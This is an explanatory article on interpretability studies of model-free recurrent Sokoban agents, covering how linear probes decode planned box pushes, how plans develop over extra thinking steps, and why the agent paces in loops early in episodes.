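# Reading and editing the plans inside model-free Sokoban agents

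## What is the agent, and why look for a plan inside it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning rule makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Some agents are designed to plan. Their builders supply a model of the environment, or have the agent learn one, and add a procedure that tries out moves in the model before the agent plays any. A model-free agent has neither the model nor the procedure, so its neural network turns observations into actions, and any foresight must come from training.

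*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) described a model-free agent that played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban well enough to look like a planner. The team, at DeepMind, judged the agent only by its behaviour. Two groups later examined the internal activity of networks of the same design, and each found a map of the agent's future pushes and steps. They reported their findings in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). The two groups worked concurrently and on separately trained agents, though Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both papers.

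### The puzzle and its levels

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The agent moves one square up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

The agent cannot pull boxes, so some pushes cannot be undone. To push a box to the right, the agent must stand on its left. A box in a corner has walls on two adjacent sides, so the agent has nowhere to stand to push it out, and the level is unsolvable unless the corner is a target. A box against a long unbroken wall is less restricted, since it can slide along the wall but never come off it. Researchers call a position with no remaining solution a deadlock. The push that causes a deadlock can come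 early and look sensible, as when a player puts the first box on the nearest target and blocks the corridor that the other boxes need.

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete when boards can be any size, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. But the boards in these studies are small, and a conventional search program run by Taufeeque's group (A\* on one processor) found the shortest solution to each in a few seconds to 15 minutes.

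The levels come from Boxoban, a dataset that the DeepMind team generated by computer and released. Every level is a 10×10 grid with a wall around the edge, an 8×8 playable area, four boxes and four targets. The levels come in three grades of difficulty: unfiltered, medium and hard. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues generated fresh levels and kept only those that a small version of their own agent, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts, so the set favours levels on which a network without memory fails. The hard set consists of 3,332 levels that a stronger version, trained until it solved about 85% of a mixture of easy and medium levels, also failed to solve in ten attempts. "Hard" therefore means hard for this family of networks, which need not match what a person or a search program would find hard.

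### The network

The agent's network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one moment to the next, with learned gates that control what the memory keeps, takes in and outputs. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and updates it by convolution, which applies the same small filter at every square, covering only that square and its near neighbours. DRC(D,N) has D such layers and runs the whole stack N times per game step. Each run is called a tick. Most of the work concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks per game step.

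In Taufeeque's version the board arrives as a 10×10 image, one pixel per square, with the colour marking a wall, box, target or agent. An encoder (two convolutional layers with 4×4 filters and no nonlinearity) turns the image into a grid with 32 numbers at each square. All three ConvLSTM layers receive this encoding at every tick. Each layer also holds two grids of its own, the hidden state *h* and the cell state *c*, again with 32 numbers per square. A follow-up from the same group, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, gives the update that a layer makes at each tick. Without the indices for layer and tick, it is

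$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + j \odot i, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

where ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The four gates *i*, *j*, *f* and *o* all have the same form. For *i* it is

$$i = \tanh\left(A * e + B * h_{\text{below}} + C * h_{\text{old}} + b\right)$$

Here \* is convolution, *A*, *B* and *C* are learned 3×3 filters, *b* is a learned constant, and *e* is the encoded board. The second term brings in the output of the layer below, and the third brings in the layer's own output from one tick earlier. The gate *f* scales the old memory, *j* scales the new content *i* as it enters, and *o* controls what appears in the hidden state. The first layer has no layer below it, so it takes the third layer's output from the previous tick. With three layers and three ticks, the network performs nine sequential layers of computation before each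 move. The states carry over to the next game step, so the network can continue work it began on the previous move.

With 3×3 filters, each pass through a layer moves information by only one square. A shortcut called pool-and-inject carries information across the board faster. For every channel (one of the 32 numbers, taken across the whole board), the network computes the mean and the maximum, mixes these linearly, and adds the result to the input at every square on the next tick. Information about one corner can reach the opposite corner quickly this way, but only as part of these summaries. After the last tick, the network flattens the third layer's hidden state into a list and passes it through 256 ordinary units. It uses their output to compute a probability for each move and a value, an estimate of the reward still to come.

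Interpretability researchers like this design because every square of the board has its own vector of 192 numbers (32 in *h* and 32 in *c*, in each of three layers). The convolutions make it natural for those numbers to concern that square, though training doesn't require it. The network is also small, at 1.29 million parameters. The 2019 paper gives about 2.04 million for its DRC(3,3), but its authors confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors.

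### Training without a model

The training reward in Taufeeque's setup is −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. A solution of 30 steps, the median length for the unfiltered training levels, earns 4 for the boxes and 10 for finishing, minus 3 for the steps, for a total of 11. Training also favours quick gains by discounting future rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward 30 steps away counts for about 40% of its face value.

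The learning rule, an actor-critic method called IMPALA, adjusts the weights θ in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where *g* is the discounted reward that followed the action *a*, *v* is the value that the network had predicted, and π is the probability it gave to that action. Actions that turned out better than predicted become more likely. Over two billion steps of play, that is nearly the whole of the instruction that the network receives.

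MuZero, a DeepMind agent, learns an explicit model of its environment and uses it to plan with Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, it grows a tree of possible continuations, uses the model to predict where each leads, passes the estimated values back up the tree, and uses them to pick a move. People wrote that search procedure, whereas a DRC agent has no hand-written search procedure and is never trained to predict the next board. Yet Bush and colleagues cite results in which DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

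Bush's agent is another DRC(3,3). It sees an 8×8 board without the outer wall, encoded symbolically with seven possible contents per square. It has a fifth action, standing still, and its penalty is only 0.01 per step, as in the 2019 paper. It was trained for far fewer steps, 250 million, and solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels, compared with 99.3% for Taufeeque's. The two agents are closely related, and a finding that holds in both is worth more than a finding in one.

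### What the behaviour showed

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior rather than mechanism. A planner, in their view, should handle new situations, learn from modest amounts of data, and do better when it has more time to compute. They pointed out that a definition requiring explicit look-ahead would exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly.

DRC(3,3) did well on all of these. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A large residual network (ResNet), which has no memory, reached 96%, and I2A, an agent with a built-in learned simulator of the environment, reached 84% when the team reran it. When trained on only 10,000 distinct levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but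 its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. The earlier I2A work reported a 34% drop in the same test.

The most suggestive result came from thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same observation again while the environment ignores its move. When the DeepMind team inserted up to ten of these steps at the start of each episode, DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler, fully connected LSTM showed no such gain. Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced the effect in their own agent. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, though the rate declined slightly beyond sixteen steps. The weights do not change during these steps and the agent receives no new information, so the improvement must come from the extra computation.

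This behaviour is not enough to show that the agent plans, because a large stock of good rules of thumb would also produce most of it. "Never push a box into a corner that is not a target" depends on only a handful of squares, and it holds on boards the agent has never seen, with four boxes or with seven. The ResNet that Taufeeque's group trained for comparison shows how far such rules can go. It can carry nothing over from one move to the next, yet it solved 97.9% of the unfiltered test levels. It fell well behind DRC(3,3) only on the medium levels, where it solved 59.4% and DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%.

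The benefit of thinking steps is harder to explain without planning. A post summarising Bush's work, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, describes a level that the agent fails by default but solves after three thinking steps. It rightly points out that looking up remembered responses would not be expected to improve with time. But a recurrent network can also benefit from extra time without planning. A rule of thumb that depends on a wall six squares away may work properly only once information about that wall has spread across the grid, and a few more ticks help it spread. Such a network would improve with thinking steps without representing its future moves anywhere. Telling this apart from planning requires looking at the activations.

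Taufeeque's group also looked for a plan because a network that pursues goals by internal reasoning may have learned goals other than those its training rewarded. The group hopes that knowing how networks represent plans and objectives will help people detect and correct such goals.

### What would count as a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. Taken alone this asks for very little, since any agent that keeps acting will produce such a sequence. Their second definition does the work. A plan is *causally represented* if some simple model *m* passes two tests. The first is prediction: from the network's present state $z_t$ and a hypothetical later state of the game $s_k$, the model recovers the action that the agent will take there,

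$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average for } k > t$$

The second is causality: if a researcher modifies $z_t$, the later actions change in the way that *m* predicts.

Because the state $s_k$ is hypothetical, the model's predictions are conditional, such as "when a box stands on this square, it will go right", and need not form an ordered list of moves. The model must be simple because a powerful enough decoder could take the layout of the board from the activations and solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then be evidence of the decoder's ability, not of a plan in the agent. Both groups use linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations and have little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves. The definition requires only "sufficient accuracy", without specifying a threshold, so a plan in this sense is partly a matter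 of degree.

Search, a separate idea in their scheme, means generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. An agent could hold a causally represented plan, and even improve it from tick to tick, without comparing candidate plans.

Bush and colleagues use a different definition of planning. They require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The first and third conditions come close to a causally represented plan. The second is an additional requirement, but it doesn't specify how the agent makes its predictions or require an explicit model. The two groups' conclusions also differ on this second condition. Bush's group concluded that its agent evaluates plans and builds them by something resembling search, while Taufeeque's reported in 2024,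 with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in the sense just given.

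## How does a linear probe read the agent's future moves?

To test whether the network's activations predict its moves, both groups labeled each square of the board based on those moves, then trained linear probes to recover the labels from the activations.

### Labelling a board by hand

Both groups label boxes in the same way. At any moment, a square's box-direction label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square: UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. If the agent will not push a box off the square in the rest of the episode, the label is NEVER. The square does not have to hold a box at that moment.

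To label the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues mark each square by how the agent will next step onto it, while Taufeeque and colleagues use the direction in which the agent will next leave it. Both label a square NEVER if the agent will not visit it again.

In this example, the board has nine open squares, with columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from top to bottom. The agent starts on A2, the box is on B2, and the target is C3. The agent moves right, which pushes the box to C2. It then walks up to B1 and right to C1, above the box, and moves down, which pushes the box onto the target. The table gives the labels before and after each move. Any square not listed in a table cell has the label NEVER.

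| Moment | Box direction | Agent's approach | Agent's departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B2 right, C2 down | B2 right, B1 up, C1 right, C2 down | A2 right, B2 up, B1 right, C1 down |
| After the push right | C2 down | B1 up, C1 right, C2 down | B2 up, B1 right, C1 down |
| After the step up | C2 down | C1 right, C2 down | B1 right, C1 down |
| After the step right | C2 down | C2 down | C1 down |
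| After the push down | none | none | none |

C2 has the box label DOWN from the start, although no box reaches it until after the first move. B2 starts as RIGHT and changes to NEVER once the box has left, because no other box will leave that square. If the agent were going to push a second box up through B2, the label would have changed to UP instead. Each label covers only the next event on its square, and the labels don't show the order of events across squares.

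The researchers can fill in the labels only after the episode ends, by working backwards from what the agent did. An agent that pushed the box down first and then right would also solve this board, in six moves, and its box labels at the start would be B2 down and B3 right. A correct label therefore describes what this particular agent will do, even if that is a mistake, such as pushing a box into a corner that makes the board unsolvable.

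Bush and colleagues describe the direction of approach inconsistently. Their definition assigns LEFT to a square that the agent enters from the left, but elsewhere in the paper the label is the direction the agent moves, which for the same step is RIGHT. The table above uses the direction of movement. Switching conventions swaps LEFT with RIGHT and UP with DOWN on every square, which doesn't affect how well a probe can score, but anyone drawing the arrows or editing the network needs to know which convention is meant. The published scores give some evidence about this, which depends on the baseline probes described below.

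### From 32 numbers to an arrow

The smallest probe that Bush and colleagues use, the 1×1 probe, takes the cell state at a single square in a single layer, after the last of the game step's three ticks. That is a list *g* of 32 numbers. For each class *k* the probe has a learned list of 32 weights, $w_k$, and computes a score called a logit:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g = \sum_{i=1}^{32} w_{k,i}\,g_i$$

The class with the largest logit is the probe's prediction. Five classes with 32 weights each make 160 weights in all.

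The probe applies the same 160 weights to each of the 64 squares, so it cannot learn, for example, that pushes are rarer near the edge. It also has no access to the walls and boxes around each square. If it marks C2 as DOWN while the box is still on B2, the 32 numbers at C2 must already contain some information about the coming push. A larger version, the 3×3 probe, also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440 weights.

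Training is ordinary logistic regression. The logits become probabilities through

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the true label. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for the three layers, five times each from different random starting weights. They collected the training data by running the finished agent for 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels, which gave about 106,600 board positions. For the test they ran it for another 1,000 episodes on levels from the validation set, giving about 25,700 positions. Each position supplies 64 labelled squares, so the training set has some 6.8 million examples for 160 weights. Many of those examples are near-duplicates, since a board changes little between moves, but a probe this small has hardly any room to memorise them. The five training runs also gave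 almost identical scores.

Even a probe this small might guess some pushes from the position alone, so Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes of the same shape on the raw observation. The 1×1 baseline receives only the contents of the square in question, while the 3×3 baseline also receives those of the neighbouring squares.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Most squares on most boards are labeled NEVER. Suppose 54 of the 64 squares have that label and the other ten have arrows. A probe that outputs NEVER for every square would be 84% accurate without detecting any plan.

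The F1 score exposes this. For a given class, precision is the share of the squares marked with that class that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the squares belonging to the class that the probe marked. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the class NEVER, the constant probe has a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.92. It never predicts any of the four directions, so it scores 0 on each. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes, here 0.92 / 5, or about 0.18. A probe has to find the rare directions to score well.

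The proportions in this example are close to the real ones. The baseline scores in Bush and colleagues imply that about nine in ten squares are labelled NEVER for boxes, and about eight in ten for the agent.

### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues plot the macro F1 scores in a chart and give the scores for each class in an appendix. Averaging the class scores gives these values:

| Label and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
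|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent's approach, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's approach, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The single-square probe does best when predicting box moves from the second layer. When it marks a square UP, a box next leaves that square upward 91% of the time, and the probe finds 92% of all the squares where this happens. Results for the other three directions are about the same. The agent's own steps are harder to predict from every layer. From the third layer, for example, the probe finds only 77% of the squares that the agent will next enter by moving left.

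The 1×1 baseline is barely better than the constant probe. Its input is just which of seven things a square contains, so it can only assign one fixed class to each. When predicting box moves, it never outputs UP, DOWN or LEFT. It outputs RIGHT for a few squares, presumably those with a box that isn't yet on a target, and is correct on 27% of them, about what a random guess among four directions would achieve.

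These baseline scores also help show whether the approach label records the direction in which the agent moves or the side from which it comes. When the 1×1 baseline predicts the agent's approach, it again predicts only RIGHT, and its precision is 27.07%, which matches its precision for boxes to the last published digit. The agent can enter a square that holds a box only by pushing the box off in the direction the agent is moving. On such a square, the approach label is the same as the box label if it records movement, and the opposite if it records the side from which the agent comes. Identical precisions for RIGHT would be expected if the label records movement, but would be a strange coincidence otherwise. The label therefore probably records movement, though this is an inference from the scores and the paper doesn't state it.

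The baseline is fairly weak, though, because it can't work out a route, so outperforming it doesn't show what the network computed. The activations might encode a fact derived from the board, such as "there is a clear run to a target on the right", that usually predicts the next push. A probe could then decode the push direction from that fact, even if the network had no plan. Distinguishing this from a plan that the network uses requires editing the activations.

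The architecture alone does not explain the scores either. Bush and colleagues retrained the probes on snapshots of the network taken every million steps during its first 50 million steps of training. The scores rose steeply at first, then more slowly, and at 50 million steps were still somewhat below those for the finished agent.

### Where on the board the information sits

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent represents each square's future at the corresponding position of the grid, rather than spreading the information over the surrounding region. They compared 1×1 probes, which read only the square itself, with 3×3 probes, which also read its eight neighbours. Adding the neighbours roughly doubles the baseline's score, because they show walls that limit where a box can go. For the box probe on layer 2, it raises the score only from 0.93 to 0.95, so most of what the neighbours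 could contribute is already in the 32 numbers at the square. Probes covering 5×5 and 7×7 areas also produced gains that were small compared with the baseline's.

The paper calls the improvement "minimal", which fits layer 2 better than the other layers. In layer 3, including the neighbouring squares raises the box score from 0.87 to 0.94, about halving the gap to a perfect score. One likely reason is that planned routes are continuous. If the square to the left has an arrow pointing right, a box is due to arrive at the current square, which helps to settle a doubtful reading. The 3×3 probe may therefore be combining several local arrows rather than finding one arrow spread across several squares, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

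Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues on the other group's network supports the local picture in more detail. They found future moves in particular channels of the hidden state. A high value at a location in one of these channels means that a box there will move in the channel's assigned direction.

Bush and colleagues compared their labels with several alternatives. One pair of simpler labels dropped the direction and recorded only whether the agent would visit a square again, or push a box off it again. These were only slightly easier to predict than the labels with directions. They should have been much easier if the network represented only which squares it would use, and not the directions. Bush and colleagues suggest that the small difference comes from squares the agent is set to visit but where it hasn't yet settled on what to do.

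Another pair of labels reversed the original two, recording how the agent next leaves a square and how a box next arrives on one. With 1×1 probes, the agent's departure was moderately harder to predict than its approach, and a box's arrival was slightly harder to predict than its departure. The original pair fits the rules of the game, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. In the nine-square example, the box labels B2 right and C2 down reappear among the agent's approach labels, but neither appears among its departure labels.

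The last alternative was a plan arranged by time instead of by place, such as the list "left, left, up, right", with one entry for each coming move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on a layer's whole cell state to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten. Each probe has 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe, yet these probes beat a raw-board baseline only slightly. The group concluded that the agent does not plan by forming a timed sequence of actions, and explained the probes' modest success as information that leaks from the map of squares. The result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read, but it fits the rest of the evidence, in which the readable information has the form "from this square, go this way", with no time attached.

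### The second group's probe

Taufeeque and colleagues built a larger probe for the same task. For each square, they joined the hidden state and the cell state of all three layers into one list of 192 numbers. With five classes, the probe has 960 weights, not counting constants. They trained it by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, a term added to the training loss in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on fewer of the 192 inputs. They tried a range of penalty strengths and learning rates and kept those with the best F1 score on a held-out 20% of the game steps.

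Taufeeque and colleagues took their data from the hard levels rather than the unfiltered ones. They wanted levels that an agent cannot solve greedily, by putting each box on the nearest free target, because predicting a greedy agent takes little foresight. They also left out the first five steps of every episode, reasoning that the plan was still forming. Their scores therefore describe the plan after it has had some time to settle, and give little evidence about its state when the agent makes its first moves.

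The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the agent-direction probe 72.3%. The agent's route is again harder to predict than the boxes' routes. This is not surprising, because the agent can often choose among several equally short walks between two pushes, and it may cross the same square many times. Hard levels probably make its route even harder to predict. The group notes that once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it goes round in cycles until time runs out. The agent labels include this wandering, whereas a box that is not moved again is labelled NEVER.

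The 86.4% from Taufeeque and colleagues and the 0.93 from Bush and colleagues measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which agent has the clearer plan. Taufeeque and colleagues treat every pairing of a square with a class as a separate yes-or-no question, pool the answers, and compute a single F1 from the totals, rather than averaging a separate F1 for each class.

Their description does not make clear whether the pool includes NEVER, which makes a very large difference to the score. If the pool includes all five classes, each wrong prediction counts as one false positive, for the class the probe chose, and one false negative, for the true class. Precision and recall are then equal, so F1 equals accuracy, and the constant probe would score 84% on the board with 54 NEVER squares. If the pool includes only the four directions, the constant probe has no true positives and scores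 0.

The second version is much more likely. The outer wall takes up 36 of the 100 squares on this group's boards, and those squares are NEVER in every position. If ten of the inner squares had arrows, the constant probe would be 90% accurate, so a trained probe with 86.4% accuracy would do worse than the constant one. The group also reports an average of about 51% for the box probe at certain moments early in an episode. That is believable as an F1 score with four rare classes, but much too low for an accuracy when more than a third of the squares are permanent wall.

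On that assumption, a closer comparison would also drop NEVER from Bush and colleagues' average. Over the four directions alone, their best 1×1 probes score about 0.92 for boxes and 0.82 for the agent. These scores are still higher than Taufeeque and colleagues', but they come from easier levels and a different agent. The agent label also records how the agent enters a square, which Bush and colleagues found easier to read than how it leaves. Other differences should favour Taufeeque and colleagues, whose probe reads all three layers at once and skips the unsettled opening steps. Nobody has run both probes on the same agent and levels, so the gap is not reliable evidence of which network plans more clearly. Each score is good evidence on its own that the activations contain information about future pushes.

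### Predicting a push fifty steps ahead

The abstract of Taufeeque and colleagues' paper describes a plan that predicts the agent's future actions about 50 steps in advance. The measurement behind this claim covers only box pushes, not the agent's other steps. The group took box moves that happened, checked the box-direction probe's earlier outputs, and found that the probe had predicted at least 90% of these moves 50 steps before they occurred.

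The 50-step figure is a form of recall. It measures how many of the agent's actual pushes had an arrow in advance, so it ignores arrows for pushes that never happened. For example, if the agent makes ten more pushes, each from a different square, and nine of the 15 arrows in the decoded plan are correct, the plan has anticipated 90% of the pushes. Its precision is only 60%, and its F1 is 72%. Removing the six false arrows would not change the 50-step figure. The overall F1 of 86.4% does penalise false arrows, but it averages over pushes at every distance, so it cannot show how many of the arrows for distant pushes are false.

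High recall is still hard to get by accident here, because the probe assigns each square a single class and so cannot predict all four directions at once. A probe that predicted the same direction for every square would correctly identify only about a quarter of the pushes.

The figure also comes only from long episodes, because a push 50 steps after a recorded position requires an episode that lasts well beyond 50 steps. The median solution for the unfiltered training levels takes 30. Some episodes are long because the solution is long, and others because the agent wandered before it pushed anything. In the second case, the very next push can be 50 steps away, and the network may hold the same few arrows for dozens of steps before it. The 50-step distance then measures how long the plan persists more than how deep it goes.

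## How does the decoded plan change before the agent commits to a move?

The network updates its state three times before every move, and a probe can read the plan after each update. Bush and colleagues used this to watch plans form during the opening steps of an episode. They published 25 examples, five for each of five recurring patterns. They designed the levels by hand to make the changes easy to follow and chose examples that illustrate the patterns, so the examples show that this network can form plans in these ways, but not how often it does. They followed only the box arrows because the agent's own route often crosses itself, which makes it hard to tell why a particular arrow has appeared.

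### Routes that grow, meet and change

Box routes grow from both ends. In one example, arrows spread backward from the lower-right target between the first tick and the fifth, until they reach the lower-right box. As the route extends backward, a square can get an arrow if a push from it would put a box on the target or on a square that already has an arrow. In another example, a route grows forward from a box in the lower right and joins one that has grown backward from a target in the upper right.

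Several routes can also grow within a single tick. In one level, routes spread backward from the two uppermost targets at once. Conventional search programs usually extend one position at a time, but a convolution applies its filter to every square simultaneously, so extending one route doesn't delay another. Taufeeque and colleagues later found filters in their own network's weights that extend routes in both directions, so the evidence for two-way growth doesn't rest only on selected pictures.

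The decoded plan can also drop a route. In one level, the plan at the first tick sends the upper-left box down into a corridor and along it to the central target. This is the shortest route for the box, and no wall blocks it, but the box would plug the corridor, and the agent couldn't get to the left of the box to push it right. It also couldn't reach the lower-left box and its target, which lie beyond the corridor. Within the first two game steps, the arrows through the corridor disappear and a longer route for the same box replaces them.

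Bush and colleagues describe this as the agent evaluating a plan, finding it infeasible and forming another. The change does depend on a fairly subtle constraint, which is where the agent can stand rather than where the box can slide. But a sequence of decoded plans can't show whether the network compared two routes or some more local signal cut off the first one, and the two groups disagree about whether the process is search.

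In another example, the decoded plan sends both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target for the first three ticks. The upper-left box can't reach any other target, so putting the lower-left box on the leftmost one would make the level unsolvable. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the plan changes to send the lower-left box to one of the targets at the top.

The agent chose its first move after the third tick, while its decoded plan still sent two boxes to the same target. This did no harm because the fatal push was still some moves away. On a level where the first push can be fatal, a correction at the fourth tick is too late.

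### Does the plan get better with each tick?

To measure the improvement on more than a few chosen levels, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks before it could move. They decoded the plan at each tick with 1×1 probes and compared it with what the agent then did. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both the box and agent labels in all three layers.

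Part of the rise may come from the probes, which were trained only on the last tick of each game step and so may decode the plan less accurately at the first two. But that can't explain an improvement from one game step to the next.

The group treats the F1 score as a measure of the plan's quality, but a plan that correctly predicts the agent's mistakes also scores well. The rise in F1 therefore shows that the plan settles. Showing that it also improves requires evidence from the agent's results.

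Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent's decoded plan also becomes more accurate over thinking steps, and longer, as measured by the chains of arrows that start at boxes. On levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails with none, the agent without thinking steps puts its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps starts by moving the wrong box, then blocks a second box while trying to place a third. After six thinking steps, it places the third box first, which leaves room for the others.

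More thinking time doesn't always help. With six thinking steps, the agent solved some levels that it had previously failed (6.87% of all medium levels), but failed others that it had previously solved (2.23%). This difference accounts for the gain of roughly 4.7 points. Among levels that it solved both times, the reward rose on some (18.98% of all medium levels) and fell on others (5.26%).

### Longer corridors need more thinking steps

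If the network builds routes square by square, longer routes should take more ticks. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels that have a corridor with one entrance. A box and a target lie at the far end. Another target is on the entrance square, with a second box beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. To solve the level, the agent must push the near box out of the way and enter the corridor.

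The group made eight designs, built each with corridor lengths of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, and rotated and reflected the results. The table shows how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels of each length. The last column adds the three ticks the network always performs before a move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
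| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

The paper's description of this set is inconsistent. It gives 80 levels for each length, but eight designs in eight orientations make only 64. It also reports the result for one thinking step at a corridor length of 4, which isn't in the set. The table lists this result under 6, on the assumption that 6 was meant. Neither error affects the overall pattern.

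Lengthening the corridor by twelve squares required nine more ticks, or about three ticks for every four squares. This rate is rough because the experiment could add time only in whole game steps.

The result also bears on a simpler explanation, that thinking steps help because information about distant squares needs time to cross the board. On an 8×8 board, any two squares are at most seven steps apart, counting diagonal steps. At one square per layer, the nine layers of computation before the first move are enough to carry information about the far box to the entrance, however long the corridor is. A 14-square corridor has to bend to fit on the board, and its length adds to the distance along the path, not the distance across the board.

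Longer corridors could require more thinking time even if the agent had no plan, because a signal that only spread through open floor, marking which squares connect to the far box, would also take longer to cross them. The decoded plans make this explanation less likely, at least in the five examples shown, which all have corridors of 14 squares. After the third tick, when the agent would normally move, the arrows for its own route lead straight into the near box and would push it onto the target. During the thinking steps, a route spreads back from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the first part of the plan changes, and the agent's route now pushes the near box aside. The agent solves all five levels with thinking steps and none without them.

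### Walking in circles

Outside experiments that hold it in place, the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained can't pause while its plan develops, because all four of its actions are moves. But it sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. The group calls this pacing and argues that training favoured it because it gives the network time to compute.

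Pacing for six extra steps adds 0.6 in penalties, and discounting reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17%. Pacing can increase the agent's return only on levels where acting immediately would often lead to failure.

The group recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, after merging any that overlapped. Most began in the first five steps of an episode, when the plan is least developed and a single bad push can still make the level unsolvable.

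To see what the plan looked like at these moments, the group used the box-direction probe on hard levels. It matched each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of another episode in which the agent wasn't pacing. The plan was clearly worse at the start of a cycle, and improved faster during it:

| Measure on hard levels | In cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the starting point | 51.1% | 68.1% |
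| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

On medium levels, the decoded plan's F1 rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and by 0.84 outside them. No box moves during a cycle, so the correct box labels stay the same and any change in F1 comes from a change in the decoded plan.

The lower starting score is good evidence that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a step in a cycle gives the network the same three ticks as any other step, and a plan that starts 17 points lower has more room to improve. The group matched the steps by time but not by the plan's starting quality or the level's difficulty. The distributions also overlap, so some cycles improve the plan no faster than ordinary steps do. The group accepts that some pacing may be accidental.

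Experiments that replace the walking with thinking steps test the explanation more directly. When the group forced six thinking steps at the start of each episode, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, the group held the agent still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent's path then matched the one it had taken after walking the cycle for at least 30 steps. In those cases, the walking seems to have contributed little besides time. Some of these paths might have stayed the same even without the thinking steps, so it would be useful to compare them with runs that skip the cycle and add no thinking steps.

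The group also retrained DRC(3,3) from scratch for 800 million steps with a fifth action, a no-op that let it stand still. The penalty for moving was always 0.1, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the run. When the penalty for standing still was smaller, the agents did it more, in place of much of the walking. The total time spent on cycles and no-ops stayed roughly constant, decreasing slightly. Because training penalises every wasted step, the similar amounts of waiting in all the runs suggest that waiting is useful. The switch from walking to standing still is weaker evidence, since it might also happen if pacing were just a habit that training had failed to remove. The share of levels solved ranged from 60% to 70% across the penalties, which the paper calls similar, although a ten-point difference is not negligible.

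The group describes the pacing as purposeful, but found little sign that the network represents it that way. A linear probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicts a cycle. Training may only have made the network less likely to push a box while its plan was unsettled. Because the agent cannot stand still, it would then walk about until the plan settled.

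### When the plan appears in training

Both groups also asked when in training the agent starts to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues took the early-training snapshots on which they had retrained their probes, gave each one 1,000 medium levels, and counted how many it solved with five thinking steps but failed without them. This count correlated strongly with the probes' macro F1 in all three layers. Snapshots whose plans the probes could barely decode gained little from thinking steps, and the benefit became reliable only once the probes could decode the plans fairly well.

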